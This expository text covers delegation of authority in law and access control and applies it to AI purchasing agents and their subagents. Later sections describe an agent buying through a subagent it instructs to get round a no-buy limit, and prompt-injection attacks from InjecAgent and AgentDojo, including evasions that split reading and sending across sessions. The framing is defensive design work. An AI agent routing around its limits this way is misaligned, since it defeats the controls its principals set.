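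The maximum limits the length of a chain but not the number of people who receive the role. If the maximum is 2, a manager can delegate to ten users who each delegate to ten more, which makes 110 delegates. Zhang and colleagues therefore let each delegator choose whether the recipient may delegate the role further. Mara can let P delegate it, and P can then delegate it to Q without letting Q do the same. This reduces the number of people who can extend the chain, but anyone allowed to delegate the role can still give it to any number of people.

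### Separation of duty

Organisations often divide a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. This practice, called separation of duty, reduces fraud and serious errors because at least two people would have to collude or make the same mistake. Delegation can undo it by giving one person enough authority to complete the whole task.

Suppose the company requires one party to place an order and another to approve the invoice. P is the buyer, and Ines in accounts is the approver. Before going on holiday, Ines delegates her role to P, which already has the details of the orders. P can now order goods and approve the invoices for them. Deceiving P once is enough to make the company pay for goods it never needed.

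In Barka and Sandhu's basic model, administrators can try to stop approvers from delegating their role to buyers by leaving the pair (approver, buyer) off the can-delegate list. But a recipient needs only one role that approvers are allowed to delegate to. If approvers can delegate to office assistants, and P is both an office assistant and a buyer, an approver can still delegate to P.

An RDM2000 condition can exclude buyers explicitly, as in "office assistant and not buyer". But the system needs only one triple that authorises a delegation, so a looser one elsewhere in the list would let P in. Zhang and colleagues have a stronger reply, an integrity rule that blocks a delegation even if a triple authorises it. For Ines's delegation, the rule is:

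error(Ines, approver, P, approver) ← conflicting(approver, buyer) & in(P, buyer)

The arrow means that the left side holds if the right side does. An administrator has declared that the two roles conflict, and P is already a buyer, so the system refuses the delegation. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a community service officer named Kevin cannot receive a conflicting role on a policing project.

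This rule checks the roles that P holds at the time of the delegation. If P places an order on Monday and gives up the buyer role that evening, Ines can delegate to it on Tuesday, and P can then approve its own order from Monday. To prevent this, the system has to record who placed each order. The rule also compares only roles, so it can miss a delegation of just the permission to approve invoices. A system that delegates individual permissions to avoid giving P too much authority therefore has to declare conflicts between permissions as well.

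Subagents create another gap. Barka and Sandhu's *Framework* counts autonomous agents as users, while RDM2000 limits users to humans for simplicity, although its formulas would work for software too. Suppose P starts a subagent, T, and Ines delegates the approver role to T. The rule allows this because T is not a buyer. But if P writes T's instructions, P still influences both decisions.

RDM2000 has another rule that prevents two conflicting users from holding the same role. It does not help here, because P and T hold different roles, but the same language can combine the two kinds of conflict:

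error(u, r, u′, r′) ← conflicting(r′, r″) & conflicting(u′, u″) & in(u″, r″)

The system refuses Ines's delegation when u′ is T, u″ is P, r′ is the approver role and r″ is the buyer role. It can do this only if a person, or the software that starts subagents, has recorded that P and T conflict.

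## Whether a delegate may delegate again

Mara chose P to place the company's orders, but she did not choose Q or R and may never have heard of S. The law's default rule here is the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate." Courts in several countries, including the United States, Britain and India, apply it to public bodies as well as private agents.

### The delegator's choice

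The usual reason for the maxim is that a delegator picks a delegate for qualities that the next person may lack. The Court of Appeals of Maryland applied this reasoning in *Wilson v. York & Maryland Line Rail Road* (1839). James Wilson had worked on the masonry of three bridges for a railway company, under contracts that made the engineer's measurement of the work final. The chief engineer, Trimble, left the measuring to an assistant named Crain and gave Crain's figures to the company. The trial court told the jury that the figures bound Wilson if Trimble had adopted them as his own and nobody had committed fraud. The appeal court disagreed because Wilson had agreed to rely on the skill and integrity of Trimble, or of whoever succeeded him as chief engineer, and might have had good reasons not to rely on a subordinate. It quoted the jurist James Kent, who wrote that an agent may not "turn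 his principal over to another, of whom he knows nothing".

The maxim concerns whether a delegate has the power to delegate again, more than whether the delegate has permission. Wilson did not have to show that Trimble had behaved badly, because Crain's measurement did not count as the one the contract required, much as wedding vows spoken by an actor in a play do not create a marriage.

People outside the chain can lose money because of this. In *Union Trust Co. v. Chicago & Lake Huron R. Co.* (1881), a federal court in Michigan had put William Bancroft in charge of an indebted railway and authorised him to raise up to $51,181.19 by selling certificates of debt. He gave a $2,500 certificate to a man named Bowes to sell, and privately told him not to accept less than its face value without asking. Bowes disposed of it, and Bancroft never received any money. A Chicago banker named Silverman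 later bought the certificate from another holder for $1,000 and asked the court for payment.

The judge accepted that Bancroft could appoint employees to run the trains, because nobody can run a railway alone. But he could not appoint someone else to sell the certificates, because the court had trusted him personally to get a good price and keep the money safe. If he had been able to appoint Bowes for this, a payment to Bowes would have counted as a payment to Bancroft, and Bancroft would not have been personally liable as long as he had chosen Bowes carefully. Instead, the judge treated Bowes as an ordinary holder who had never paid for the certificate. Silverman had no better claim than Bowes and got nothing.

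The maxim that a delegate may not delegate has exceptions where the reason for it does not apply. The Illinois Supreme Court, in *Eldridge v. Holway* (1857), confined it to cases that involve personal confidence, skill or judgement. It therefore does not cover the many acts in an agent's work that anyone could do equally well and that the agent would find very inconvenient to do in person.

The two kinds of act are harder to separate within one job. In the English case *John McCann & Co v Pow*, according to isurv's summary, a seller dealt directly with a buyer and assumed that no commission was due. The seller's estate agents later discovered that a second firm had sent the buyer. They claimed commission, arguing that the second firm was acting for them and had only routine duties. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument and the claim, holding that an estate agent has a position of discretion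 and trust and so has no implied authority to appoint somebody else.

Section 2349 of the California Civil Code turns the exceptions into a list. Unless the principal has forbidden it, an agent can delegate in four cases and no others:

- The act is purely mechanical.
- The agent cannot perform the act, and the person it appoints lawfully can.
- Local usage is to delegate such powers.
- The principal has specially authorised the delegation.

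If P were a human buyer, sending a completed form to a fixed supplier would fall under the first exception, but choosing the supplier and the price would not. The third exception could become very wide for AI agents. Once everyone who deploys a purchasing agent knows that such agents start subagents, an agent's vendor could argue that a customer who said nothing had accepted the practice.

### Legal subagents

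The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, defines a legal subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the legal subagent's conduct. The legal subagent is an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, and so owes duties to both.

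An agent may appoint a legal subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. "Authority" here means roughly a power in Hohfeld's sense. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and apparent authority depends on what a third party reasonably believes about the agent's authority. In both cases, the belief must be based on what the principal has said or done.

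An agent can therefore have apparent authority to appoint a legal subagent even after the principal has privately told it not to. The appointment is effective, like the marriage performed by Makinson's priest, but the agent has breached a separate duty to stay within its actual authority.

English judges were more cautious about the direct link between the principal and the legal subagent. In *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a shipowner consigned a steamer to agents in China to sell for at least 90,000 dollars. With the owner's approval, they appointed a merchant, Alt, to sell it in Japan. Alt bought the ship himself for 90,000 dollars and resold it to a Japanese prince for 160,000. The Court of Appeal ordered him to account to the owner for the profit, as if the owner had employed him directly, but it described this as a special case.

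Q and S cannot be legal subagents under the *Restatement*, because a legal subagent must be a person. *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents would be unsuitable even if they were legal persons. Under agency law, a legal subagent is supposed to be personally liable to the principal and to put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. An AI agent has no assets to pay damages with, and its developer's instructions override its user's for safety reasons. Srinivasan (2026) observes that recent legal scholarship on AI still models a single principal directing a single agent, rather than a chain of delegation.

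### A flag or a number

A court can work out afterwards whether the principal would have accepted a second delegate, but a computer system needs a setting it can check before it acts. The simplest is a flag on each grant. The recipient may use the permission either way, but may delegate it only if the flag is true.

SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) is a design for digital certificates that attach permissions directly to cryptographic keys. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) describes how SPKI's designers chose a flag after disagreeing over three options.

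Some people wanted no control over delegation. Someone who may use a permission but not delegate it can still lend out the private key, or set up a service that signs any request another person sends. A ban on delegation would stop neither and might encourage people to share keys, which is a worse practice than open delegation.

The argument for a flag controlling further delegation was that some delegators have good reason to deal with each delegate directly. For example, the US Commerce Department might let manufacturers declare their own encryption software exportable. It would want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not want one to pass the permission to another.

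The original design used a number to limit how many further steps a grant could take. Ellison et al. report that the group dropped it because nobody could predict the right number. A user may always need one more level, such as a temporary signing key for a laptop. The number also did little to stop a permission from spreading because, like RDM2000's maximum, it did not limit the width of the delegation tree.

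The designers admitted that the argument for no control had logical appeal, but they assumed that users would value their private keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. A user could still run a signing service, though lack of a network connection might prevent it. This answer is weaker for AI agents, because most of them are connected to a network and an agent has no personal reason to guard a key unless its developers have given it one. If Q may order but not delegate, S can still ask Q for paper, and Q can order it.

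The ban would still provide some protection in that case. The order goes out under Q's signature, the system counts it against Q's limit, and S cannot place another order without Q. Lending S the key would remove all three protections.

A flag works well when authority follows a stable hierarchy. Ellison et al. describe a firewall for US military computers that stores a single entry, which gives the Secretary of Defense's key the right to delegate all access. The Secretary passes this right to subordinates, who pass parts of it to theirs, until someone receives permission to use one protocol without the right to delegate it. The firewall doesn't need a list of everyone with access or a rule about who in the Army may admit someone from the Navy.

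But a flag gives the delegator only two choices. If Mara sets it to false, P has to do all the ordering itself. If she sets it to true, P can delegate to anyone, and can let them delegate to anyone too. She also cannot let P appoint buyers without letting it buy, because SPKI's designers reasoned that an agent in P's position could get around that limit by granting the permission to a second key of its own.

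### Powers inside powers

The calculus of authority certificates gives the delegator more choices by separating the permission to act from the power to create that permission. Babak Sadighi Firozabadi, Marek Sergot and Olav Bandmann set it out in *Using Authority Certificates to Create Management Structures* (2001). It has two kinds of term, written here in a slightly simplified form:

- perm(S, order) means that S has permission to order.
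- pow(Q, φ) means that Q has the power to make φ true by issuing a certificate. Here φ is either a permission or another power.

Because one pow term can contain another, Mara can write a grant to P that covers the whole chain down to S:

pow(P, pow(Q, perm(S, order)))

P now has the power to give Q the power to give S permission to order. The term does not let P order anything or appoint S directly. If Mara wants P to order, she has to issue perm(P, order) separately. To let P give Q and R permission to order, she has to issue pow(P, perm(Q, order)) and pow(P, perm(R, order)).

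S gets its permission after three certificates:

1. Mara issues pow(P, pow(Q, perm(S, order))).
2. P issues pow(Q, perm(S, order)).
3. Q issues perm(S, order).

Each step removes the outermost pow. A certificate is effective if its issuer had the power to create what it declares. Mara is a source of authority, so her certificate doesn't need another certificate to support it. Her certificate supports P's, which supports Q's, so S may order. A chain that begins with a source of authority is called rooted.

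If Mara omits the outer pow and issues only pow(Q, perm(S, order)), Q can appoint S immediately, and P has no part in the decision. If Mara issues nothing and P issues that same term, P's certificate is not effective. Q gains no power from it, so Q's certificate for S is not effective either. Both certificates carry valid signatures, but a signature proves who issued a certificate, not that the issuer had the power to issue it.

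Oren and colleagues' tuples nest in much the same way. The calculus also records who issued each certificate and when, so a program can work out from a collection of certificates whether S had permission to order on a particular day. The drawback, as with SPKI's number, is that somebody has to decide in advance how many levels the chain will have.

Rei, a policy language for web services and networked devices, avoids unlimited nesting of delegation rights. *The Why and How of Delegations in Distributed Security Systems* defines three rights over an action: to perform it, to let others perform it, and to let others delegate it. The third right covers every further level of delegation. Rei's designers thought that in principle they should have divided the third right further, but they expected the conditions on each right to control how far a delegation spreads.

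These conditions accumulate. In one Rei example, Amy is allowed to let members of a certain group print, but not to print herself. She delegates printing to Tim on condition that he works for ABC Labs. Tim can then print only if he belongs to the group and works for ABC Labs.

### Approving a grant afterwards

Certificates do not always arrive in the right order. Suppose that on Monday Q issues pow(S, perm(V, order)), where V is another purchasing agent, and S then issues perm(V, order). Q has no power to issue its certificate. S's certificate would be effective if Q's were, but nothing connects Q's to a source of authority, so the two certificates form a dormant chain.

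On Tuesday, Mara can activate the chain by issuing pow(Q, pow(S, perm(V, order))) with effect from Monday. The calculus allows this because it records when someone issues a certificate separately from the period in which the power or permission holds, and that period can start in the past. Once she does, the chain is rooted and V has had permission to order since Monday.

Legislatures sometimes legalise unauthorised delegations retroactively. In 2006, the UK Parliament did this for the Housing Corporation, a public body that had delegated its statutory functions without lawful authority for 40 years.

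Only someone with the necessary power can give this approval. Trimble adopted Crain's measurement, but he had no power to appoint Crain, so adopting the measurement could not make it binding. Wilson and the railway company could presumably have agreed to accept it, since they could change their own contract.

Late approval can also cover more than the approver intended. If Mara names V in her certificate, she approves one grant. If she leaves V's name blank, she also approves S's grants to any other agents for whom Q has already issued S a similar certificate, including grants she has never seen. By Tuesday, a human deputy might have made two or three such grants, but a subagent that delegates automatically could have made hundreds.

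Retroactive permission also has practical limits. If the ordering system rejected V's order on Monday, Tuesday's certificate does not make it go through. But if the order did go through, the certificate may determine whether V broke a rule and whether the company has to pay.

### Rules on the shape of the chain

Mara may not care how many agents stand between her and the final order, as long as they all belong to the company. Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi, in *Constrained Delegation* (2002), let a delegator write such a rule as a regular expression, the kind of pattern programmers use to search text. Each letter stands for a condition on one member of the chain, usually that it belongs to a certain group. A star after a letter allows any number of members in a row that meet that condition, including none.

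The pattern ABBC, for example, allows a chain of one member of A, two members of B and one member of C, in that order. The pattern AB\*C allows any number of members of B in the middle. The last member of the chain uses the permission, and the others can only pass it on.

Their main example involves two organisations. Organisation A has sensitive documents and hires organisation B to administer access to them. B's staff should be able to give A's users access, following A's policies, but should not be able to read the documents themselves. Let A₀ be the owner of a document and B₀ a trusted group within B. A₀ issues B₀ a certificate with this pattern:

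B₀ B\* A

B₀ can authorise a member of A directly or delegate that task to colleagues, who can delegate it further. B can organise this work as it likes, but every chain has to end with a member of A. If nobody belongs to both organisations, no one in B can use the certificate to get permission to read a document.

A central server checks each grant using a procedure called extraction. When a delegate wants to pass a permission on, the server keeps only those chains allowed by the delegate's certificate whose first condition the delegate meets at that moment. It then deletes that first condition from each chain. The delegate can grant at most what remains, and may narrow it by dropping some chains, tightening the conditions or reducing the permission itself.

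In an example from Bandmann and colleagues, a certificate allows four chains:

A₁A₂A₃, B₁B₂B₃B₄, C₁C₂ and D₁D₂D₃

A delegate who meets conditions A₁, C₁ and D₁, but not B₁, can pass on the chains A₂A₃, C₂ and D₂D₃. Someone who meets C₂ can then use the permission, because C₂ is the only condition in its chain. Someone who meets only A₂ cannot use the permission but can pass it to someone who meets A₃.

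In the two-organisation case, extraction leaves B₀ with B\*A. B₀ can issue a certificate with the pattern B₁B\*A, where B₁ is a group of colleagues. If B₀ tries to let its colleagues read the document by issuing a certificate with just B₁, the server rejects the certificate because the chain does not end in A. Rejected certificates never enter the database, so this system has no dormant chains for anyone to approve later.

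The server compares each new certificate with an earlier one and does not re-examine the whole chain. Bandmann and colleagues prove that this is enough to enforce a rule that somebody set ten steps earlier. Their soundness theorem states that if an agent has a permission, a series of certificates leads back to one of the system's initial certificates, and a delegation chain satisfies all of them. In such a chain, the steps happened in the right order, the permission never grew, and each member met its condition at the time of its own step.

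The proof works backwards from the certificate in the database that gives the agent its permission. Unless that certificate is an initial one, the server accepted it because of an earlier one. The issue times get strictly earlier at each step, so the search must eventually reach an initial certificate. A second argument restores the deleted conditions one at a time and shows that the complete chain fits each pattern.

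The theorem assumes that the groups are correct and depends on when the server checks them. An agent that leaves a group can no longer use a permission reserved for that group, but its earlier grants remain in the database. Bandmann and colleagues leave revocation for later work.

Conditions can cover more than membership. In another example, a national command lets United Nations staff arrange for Swedish forces to use its supplies, but the last UN staff member in the chain can make the final grant only during an emergency alert. A company could similarly require a human manager to make the final grant before an outside agent can place orders.

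The same notation can represent the other ways of controlling sub-delegation. In the following table, K is the company's other purchasing agents, H its human managers, V a group of outside agents, and "any" a condition that everyone meets. The groups do not overlap, and P belongs to none of them. The range [0,2], an extension that Bandmann and colleagues suggest, means the condition before it can occur up to twice.

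| Pattern in Mara's grant | Can P order? | Who else can get permission to order? |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Nobody |
| P any\* | Yes | Anyone, after any number of steps |
| P any[0,2] | Yes | Anyone, within two further steps |
| P K | No | Members of K that P appoints |
| P K\* | Yes | Members of K, appointed by P or by each other |
| P K\* H V | No | Members of V, if a human manager makes the final grant |

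The patterns `P` and `P any*` correspond to the two values of SPKI's flag, and `P any[0,2]` corresponds to a depth limit. `P K` has the same effect as issuing `pow(P, perm(x, order))` for every agent `x` in `K`.

### How many steps, or which agents

A depth limit is easy to apply. Each certificate contains a number, and each delegate must write a smaller one in any certificate it issues. This requires no knowledge of the agents, so the limit also works for subagents that do not exist yet and for services in different companies that share no list of groups. It is a sensible protection against a faulty agent that keeps starting subagents, each of which starts more.

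But the reason for the maxim has little to do with the depth of delegation. Kent objected to a substitute the principal knows nothing about, and even a substitute one step away can be a stranger. A one-step limit would let P give Mara's permission to an unknown company's agent but prevent it from using two layers of its own company's agents to divide up a large order, which is probably the opposite of what Mara would want.

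A rule about what kinds of delegate are allowed comes closer to what she wants, because she can set limits without choosing each delegate herself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes similar rules for AI agents and calls them meta-permissions.

Whoever decides which agents belong to K also decides who can receive Mara's permission. If P can start a subagent and register it in K, the pattern P K\* allows almost everything that P any\* does. Administrators therefore need to control registration themselves, or define the group by something P cannot change, such as which company operates the agent.

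It is also unclear what membership should mean for AI agents. When P starts a subagent that runs the same model, Mara arguably gets the same skill that she chose, though Wilson could not say this about Crain. But the subagent works from instructions that P wrote, and it may know nothing about what Mara told P. It would belong to a group defined by model, but might not belong to one defined by who wrote its instructions. Defining the group by model is probably good enough for a task such as comparing prices, but probably not for approving payments, since one misleading document that P reads could affect every subagent it instructs.

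Where a central server already checks each grant, membership seems the better main control, with a depth limit as a backup. Neither limits the number of delegates or their combined spending, so those need a separate check.

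## Whether authority can grow along a chain

In Bandmann and colleagues' outsourcing case, organisation B's staff let users read documents that the staff may not read themselves. Authority has not grown along this chain, because the documents' owner always meant users to have access and left B only to choose which users. Amplification occurs when someone in the chain can do more than the source authorised.

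### Granting what one does not have

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a simple system in which a file's owner can give anyone the right to read it, even without having that right. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li) uses a similar example in which the owner can grant that right only while holding it. The looser rule suits an administrator, and the stricter one suits somebody sharing their own access.

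Under the looser rule, though, the owner can also grant itself the right to read whenever it likes. Ellison et al. made the same point about SPKI, where a delegator could grant the permission to a second key of its own.

This argument holds only if the delegator can create a new recipient and the system will accept that recipient. Both are true in SPKI, where anyone can make a key. Bandmann and colleagues reply that a system that needs the distinction has to restrict which keys can receive a permission, or use another mechanism such as access lists. In their design, a clerk at B can create any number of keys but still cannot read the documents, because creating keys does not make the clerk a member of organisation A.

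None of these papers covers AI agents, but the argument probably also applies to an agent that can start others. Suppose Mara lets P appoint buyers but not buy. P starts a subagent, gives it permission to order and tells it what to order. If the ordering system accepts any new subagent as a buyer, P can buy through the subagent, just as the SPKI delegator can act through a second key.

Preventing P from registering buyers helps, but less than it does with B's clerk, because P may still write the instructions for a buyer that somebody else has approved. A human colleague might refuse to place orders for someone who isn't allowed to place them, but a subagent that treats P's messages as its task probably won't.

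### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that each grant may narrow the scope but never widen it. To state it in a way that allows for administrators, let U(a) be the acts that agent a may perform, and C(a) the acts that a may authorise others to perform. When a makes a grant to b, let U′(b) and C′(b) be what the grant adds to b's authority. The rule is:

U′(b) ⊆ C(a) and C′(b) ⊆ C(a)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If every grant in a chain obeys the rule, then whatever a delegate receives through the chain is contained in C(source). The rule doesn't require b's permissions to be contained in U(a), so B's clerk satisfies it. Many systems use a stricter version with a single scope for both purposes, which is easier to check but rules out the clerk.

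A system can enforce attenuation by refusing a grant that is too wide, as Bandmann and colleagues' server does, or by narrowing it, as SPKI does. The software that checks a chain of SPKI certificates intersects their permissions. If one certificate allows file transfer with a whole computer and the next allows it with only one directory on that computer, the chain allows file transfer only with that directory. The result is the same if the order is reversed, so a delegate can't extend anyone's authority by writing a wider certificate.

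The rule covers only authority that came from the source, but agents also acquire things of their own. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend and improve themselves, points out that a child's authority can therefore fall outside the grant stored for the root of the tree. Each agent has its own references and mail, which the stored grant does not list, and its children receive access to them. The correct bound is the root's grant plus whatever each ancestor owns. A parent that shares its own mail is a source of authority over that mail, so sharing it does not amplify authority.

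### A theorem about one chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, applies attenuation to AI agents that start subagents. A scope has four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R contains the resources an agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X contains pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session. Combining two scopes keeps only what both allow and everything that either prohibits:

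S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When agent P starts agent Q, software outside both agents gives Q only the access that is in both P's scope and the scope defined for Q's role. If Q's role includes the payroll files but P's scope does not, Q cannot access them. This is the stricter version of attenuation, so an agent in this system cannot grant access that it lacks.

Muruaga's monotonicity theorem also limits how much damage a delegate can do. Administrators give each resource r a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1 for the harm that misuse could cause. Each agent p has a ceiling, max(p), and a record of how much it has used up, used(p). Its blast radius is the set of resources it can still afford to touch:

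BR(p) = {r in R(p) : blast(r) ≤ max(p) − used(p)}

Under the theorem, BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁) for every agent pᵢ in a chain and its delegator pᵢ₋₁. The delegate's resources are a subset of the delegator's because scopes only narrow. Its ceiling is no higher than the delegator's, and it inherits the delegator's past use, so its remaining allowance is no larger. Anything within the delegate's resources and remaining allowance is therefore also within the delegator's. The same argument applies at every step of the chain.

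Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. By default, each delegate's ceiling is 70% of its delegator's. Suppose P has a ceiling of 0.9 and all three resources in its scope, so it can act on any one of them. Its delegate Q has a ceiling of 0.63 and cannot act on the customer record. Q's delegate S has a ceiling of 0.441 and can still edit the document, unless it has already changed a calendar entry, which would leave it with 0.301. Without the 70% factor, the theorem would still hold, but the blast radius could stay the same at every step.

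The proof assumes that the scores are the same for every agent in the chain and that each delegate inherits its delegator's past use. The second assumption has to remain true after the delegation. If P starts Q and then uses 0.5, P has 0.4 left. Unless the system also updates Q's record, Q still has 0.63 and can access things that P no longer can.

Muruaga ran the reference implementation on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all of them gave the expected result. But the theorem covers only comparisons between an agent and those above it in its own chain, so it doesn't cover the comparison between Q and R.

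### One budget, two delegates

Suppose P has €5,000 and gives Q and R permission to spend €4,000 each. Each grant is narrower than P's own permission, so both obey attenuation, yet Q and R can spend €8,000 between them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain that a scope determines which operations an agent may perform, and two agents can hold copies of it without making it any wider. A budget is different because spending uses it up. The limit P needs is on the sum:

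budget(Q) + budget(R) + P's own spending ≤ €5,000

A spending limit in each token does not by itself limit total spending. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for proving which agent delegated what, puts a spending ceiling in each token but leaves control of total spending to the software that runs the agents. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets, though not all involved delegation.

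One remedy is for Q and R to make every purchase from a shared €5,000 account while keeping their individual limits of €4,000. Either agent can then use what the other doesn't need. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data an agent can obtain, similarly uses one ledger for all of a task's descendants. If a parent and child ask for the same fact, it counts only once.

The account has to check the balance and deduct the money in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. Suppose €1,000 remains and Q and R both try to spend it. If each reads the balance before the other has paid, both see €1,000, both spend it, and both record a new balance of zero. The company has overspent by €1,000, and the final balance doesn't show it.

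The other remedy is to divide the money. P gives Q and R €2,500 each and keeps nothing. They can then spend without consulting a central account, even if the network between them fails. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structured sessions between AI agents, subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's when the parent hands over work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so P could have raised its own budget to €6,000 by giving Q minus €1,000. *Token Budgets* uses a data type in the programming language Rust to make errors in the division less likely. The compiler rejects any program that tries to spend a budget after giving it away, but this protects only code within the same program.

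Dividing the budget can leave R short of money while Q has some to spare, so P will want unspent money back. *L3M* returns a retired child's loan to its parent. Zhu and Wang show that this is dangerous if the child may still have a purchase in progress. Suppose Q sends an order for €2,500 and gets no reply. P decides that Q has failed and gives the €2,500 to R, which spends €5,000 in all. Then Q's order goes through, bringing total spending to €7,500.

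A longer wait would not solve this. P sees the same silence whether the order never arrived or the supplier accepted it and the reply got lost. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the money therefore stays reserved until P has either an authenticated receipt or proof that the supplier's gateway has not accepted the order and never will. At every moment, the records satisfy:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

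If neither a receipt nor a proof arrives, nobody can use that money again. The guarantee also requires every purchase to go through a gateway that enforces a maximum charge. An agent with a company credit card could bypass the gateway.

Combining budgets further down the chain causes a related problem. S has money from both Q and Leo. S can add the two amounts if Leo's €5,000 is separate from Mara's, but if both managers draw on the same departmental budget, the total may count some euros twice. Zhu and Wang allow an agent to merge budgets only when the records show that they do not overlap, so the system has to record each grant's source as well as its amount.

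### Harmless permissions in combination

Suppose Q may read the company's confidential supplier contracts but cannot send anything outside, while R may email suppliers but cannot read the contracts. Q summarizes one supplier's prices for R, and R emails the summary to a competing supplier, without either agent exceeding its own permissions.

Whether authority has grown depends on what Mara authorized P to do. If she let P read contracts and send emails without conditions, P could have leaked the prices itself, and the mistake was hers. If she allowed either act but prohibited combining them, Q and R have together done something nobody in the chain had permission to do.

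The set X in Muruaga's scopes records prohibitions of this kind. Delegation can add pairs to X but never remove them. The system also keeps one history of actions for the whole session, including those of earlier agents in the chain, and checks each new action against it. Without this shared history, the prohibitions would not stop the leak, because Q never sends anything and R never reads a contract.

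Muruaga proves that this works if every prohibited outcome requires some pair of action types and X contains at least one such pair for each outcome. Whichever action of the pair comes second, the history already contains the first, so the system refuses the second. The proof has three conditions:

- The list of pairs is complete.
- The system considers one action at a time. Otherwise it could approve Q's reading and R's email before recording either.
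- The list does not change during the session.

Some attacks take more than two steps. An agent might read a contract, copy it into an ordinary document and send that document through an internal channel, without performing any prohibited pair of actions. Muruaga therefore adds lists of longer prohibited sequences. An attacker can also read in one session and send in another, which worked in Muruaga's tests because each session starts with an empty history.

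The system's protection against data theft depended heavily on the list of pairs being complete. With the full list, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks that try to hijack an agent through the content it reads. After Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. The benchmark's other attacks do direct harm, often with one permitted action, and 60.4% of them succeeded even with the full list.

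A second experiment used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen action directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Without the defence, attacks that send data or money outside succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting. With the defence, none succeeded. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records. These two reductions came mainly from a separate check that compares each action with the user's declared task. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate task, such as creating a calendar event.

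These experiments are good evidence for checking combinations outside the model. They are weaker evidence about delegation, because only the 99 chain scenarios tested longer chains of agents, and Muruaga designed those himself.

The protection also lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed. Across 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved those actions. Completion of banking tasks fell more than average, from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

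Some loss is probably unavoidable with unordered pairs. If P emails a supplier in the morning, it cannot read a confidential contract later in the same session, even though that email cannot have leaked the contract. Blocking the next email would be enough. Muruaga's design lets a user's declared task lift particular restrictions before the session starts, but the theorem then no longer covers the pairs it affects.

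### Getting someone else to do it

An agent can also benefit from authority that nobody granted it. Q cannot change a supplier's bank details, but suppose a finance agent, F, can. Q asks F to change them, and F does. Neither agent's scope has changed, so a check on grants finds nothing wrong.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. The compiler collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

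The compiler was supposed to use its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Checking the file name would not have worked well, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

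Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

F could work the same way if Q had to supply the authority for each change it requested. Attenuation would then apply again, because Q can supply only the authority it has. But F may exist to do things that other agents cannot. An employee who moves house cannot edit the payroll records, so a payroll clerk does it for them after checking the request. In such cases F has to judge whether the request is proper, including whether to believe any report from Q that Mara has approved the change, and rules about the size of grants cannot settle this.

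### What can be decided in advance

Before starting these agents, Mara might want to know whether any sequence of allowed steps could give one of them the right to change bank details. Harrison and colleagues called this the safety question and showed that no method can answer it for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject, meaning a user or running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it:

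if own in (owner, file), then enter read into (friend, file)

A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell of the table that did not contain it. Since an owner can always give a right away, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before asking whether a right can leak. Mara would remove herself and Leo, then ask what the agents could do without them.

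The proof uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues show how to build an access-control system that imitates any Turing machine:

1. Each square that the machine has visited becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
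2. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the square that the machine is reading.
4. Each of the machine's instructions becomes one or two commands. A command tests for the right state and symbol, replaces the symbol, and moves the new state to a neighbouring subject.
5. If the machine moves past the last square, a command creates a new subject.

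The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A general method for the safety question would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no method can do. Harrison and colleagues add that there is a single fixed set of commands for which no method can answer the safety question for every starting table.

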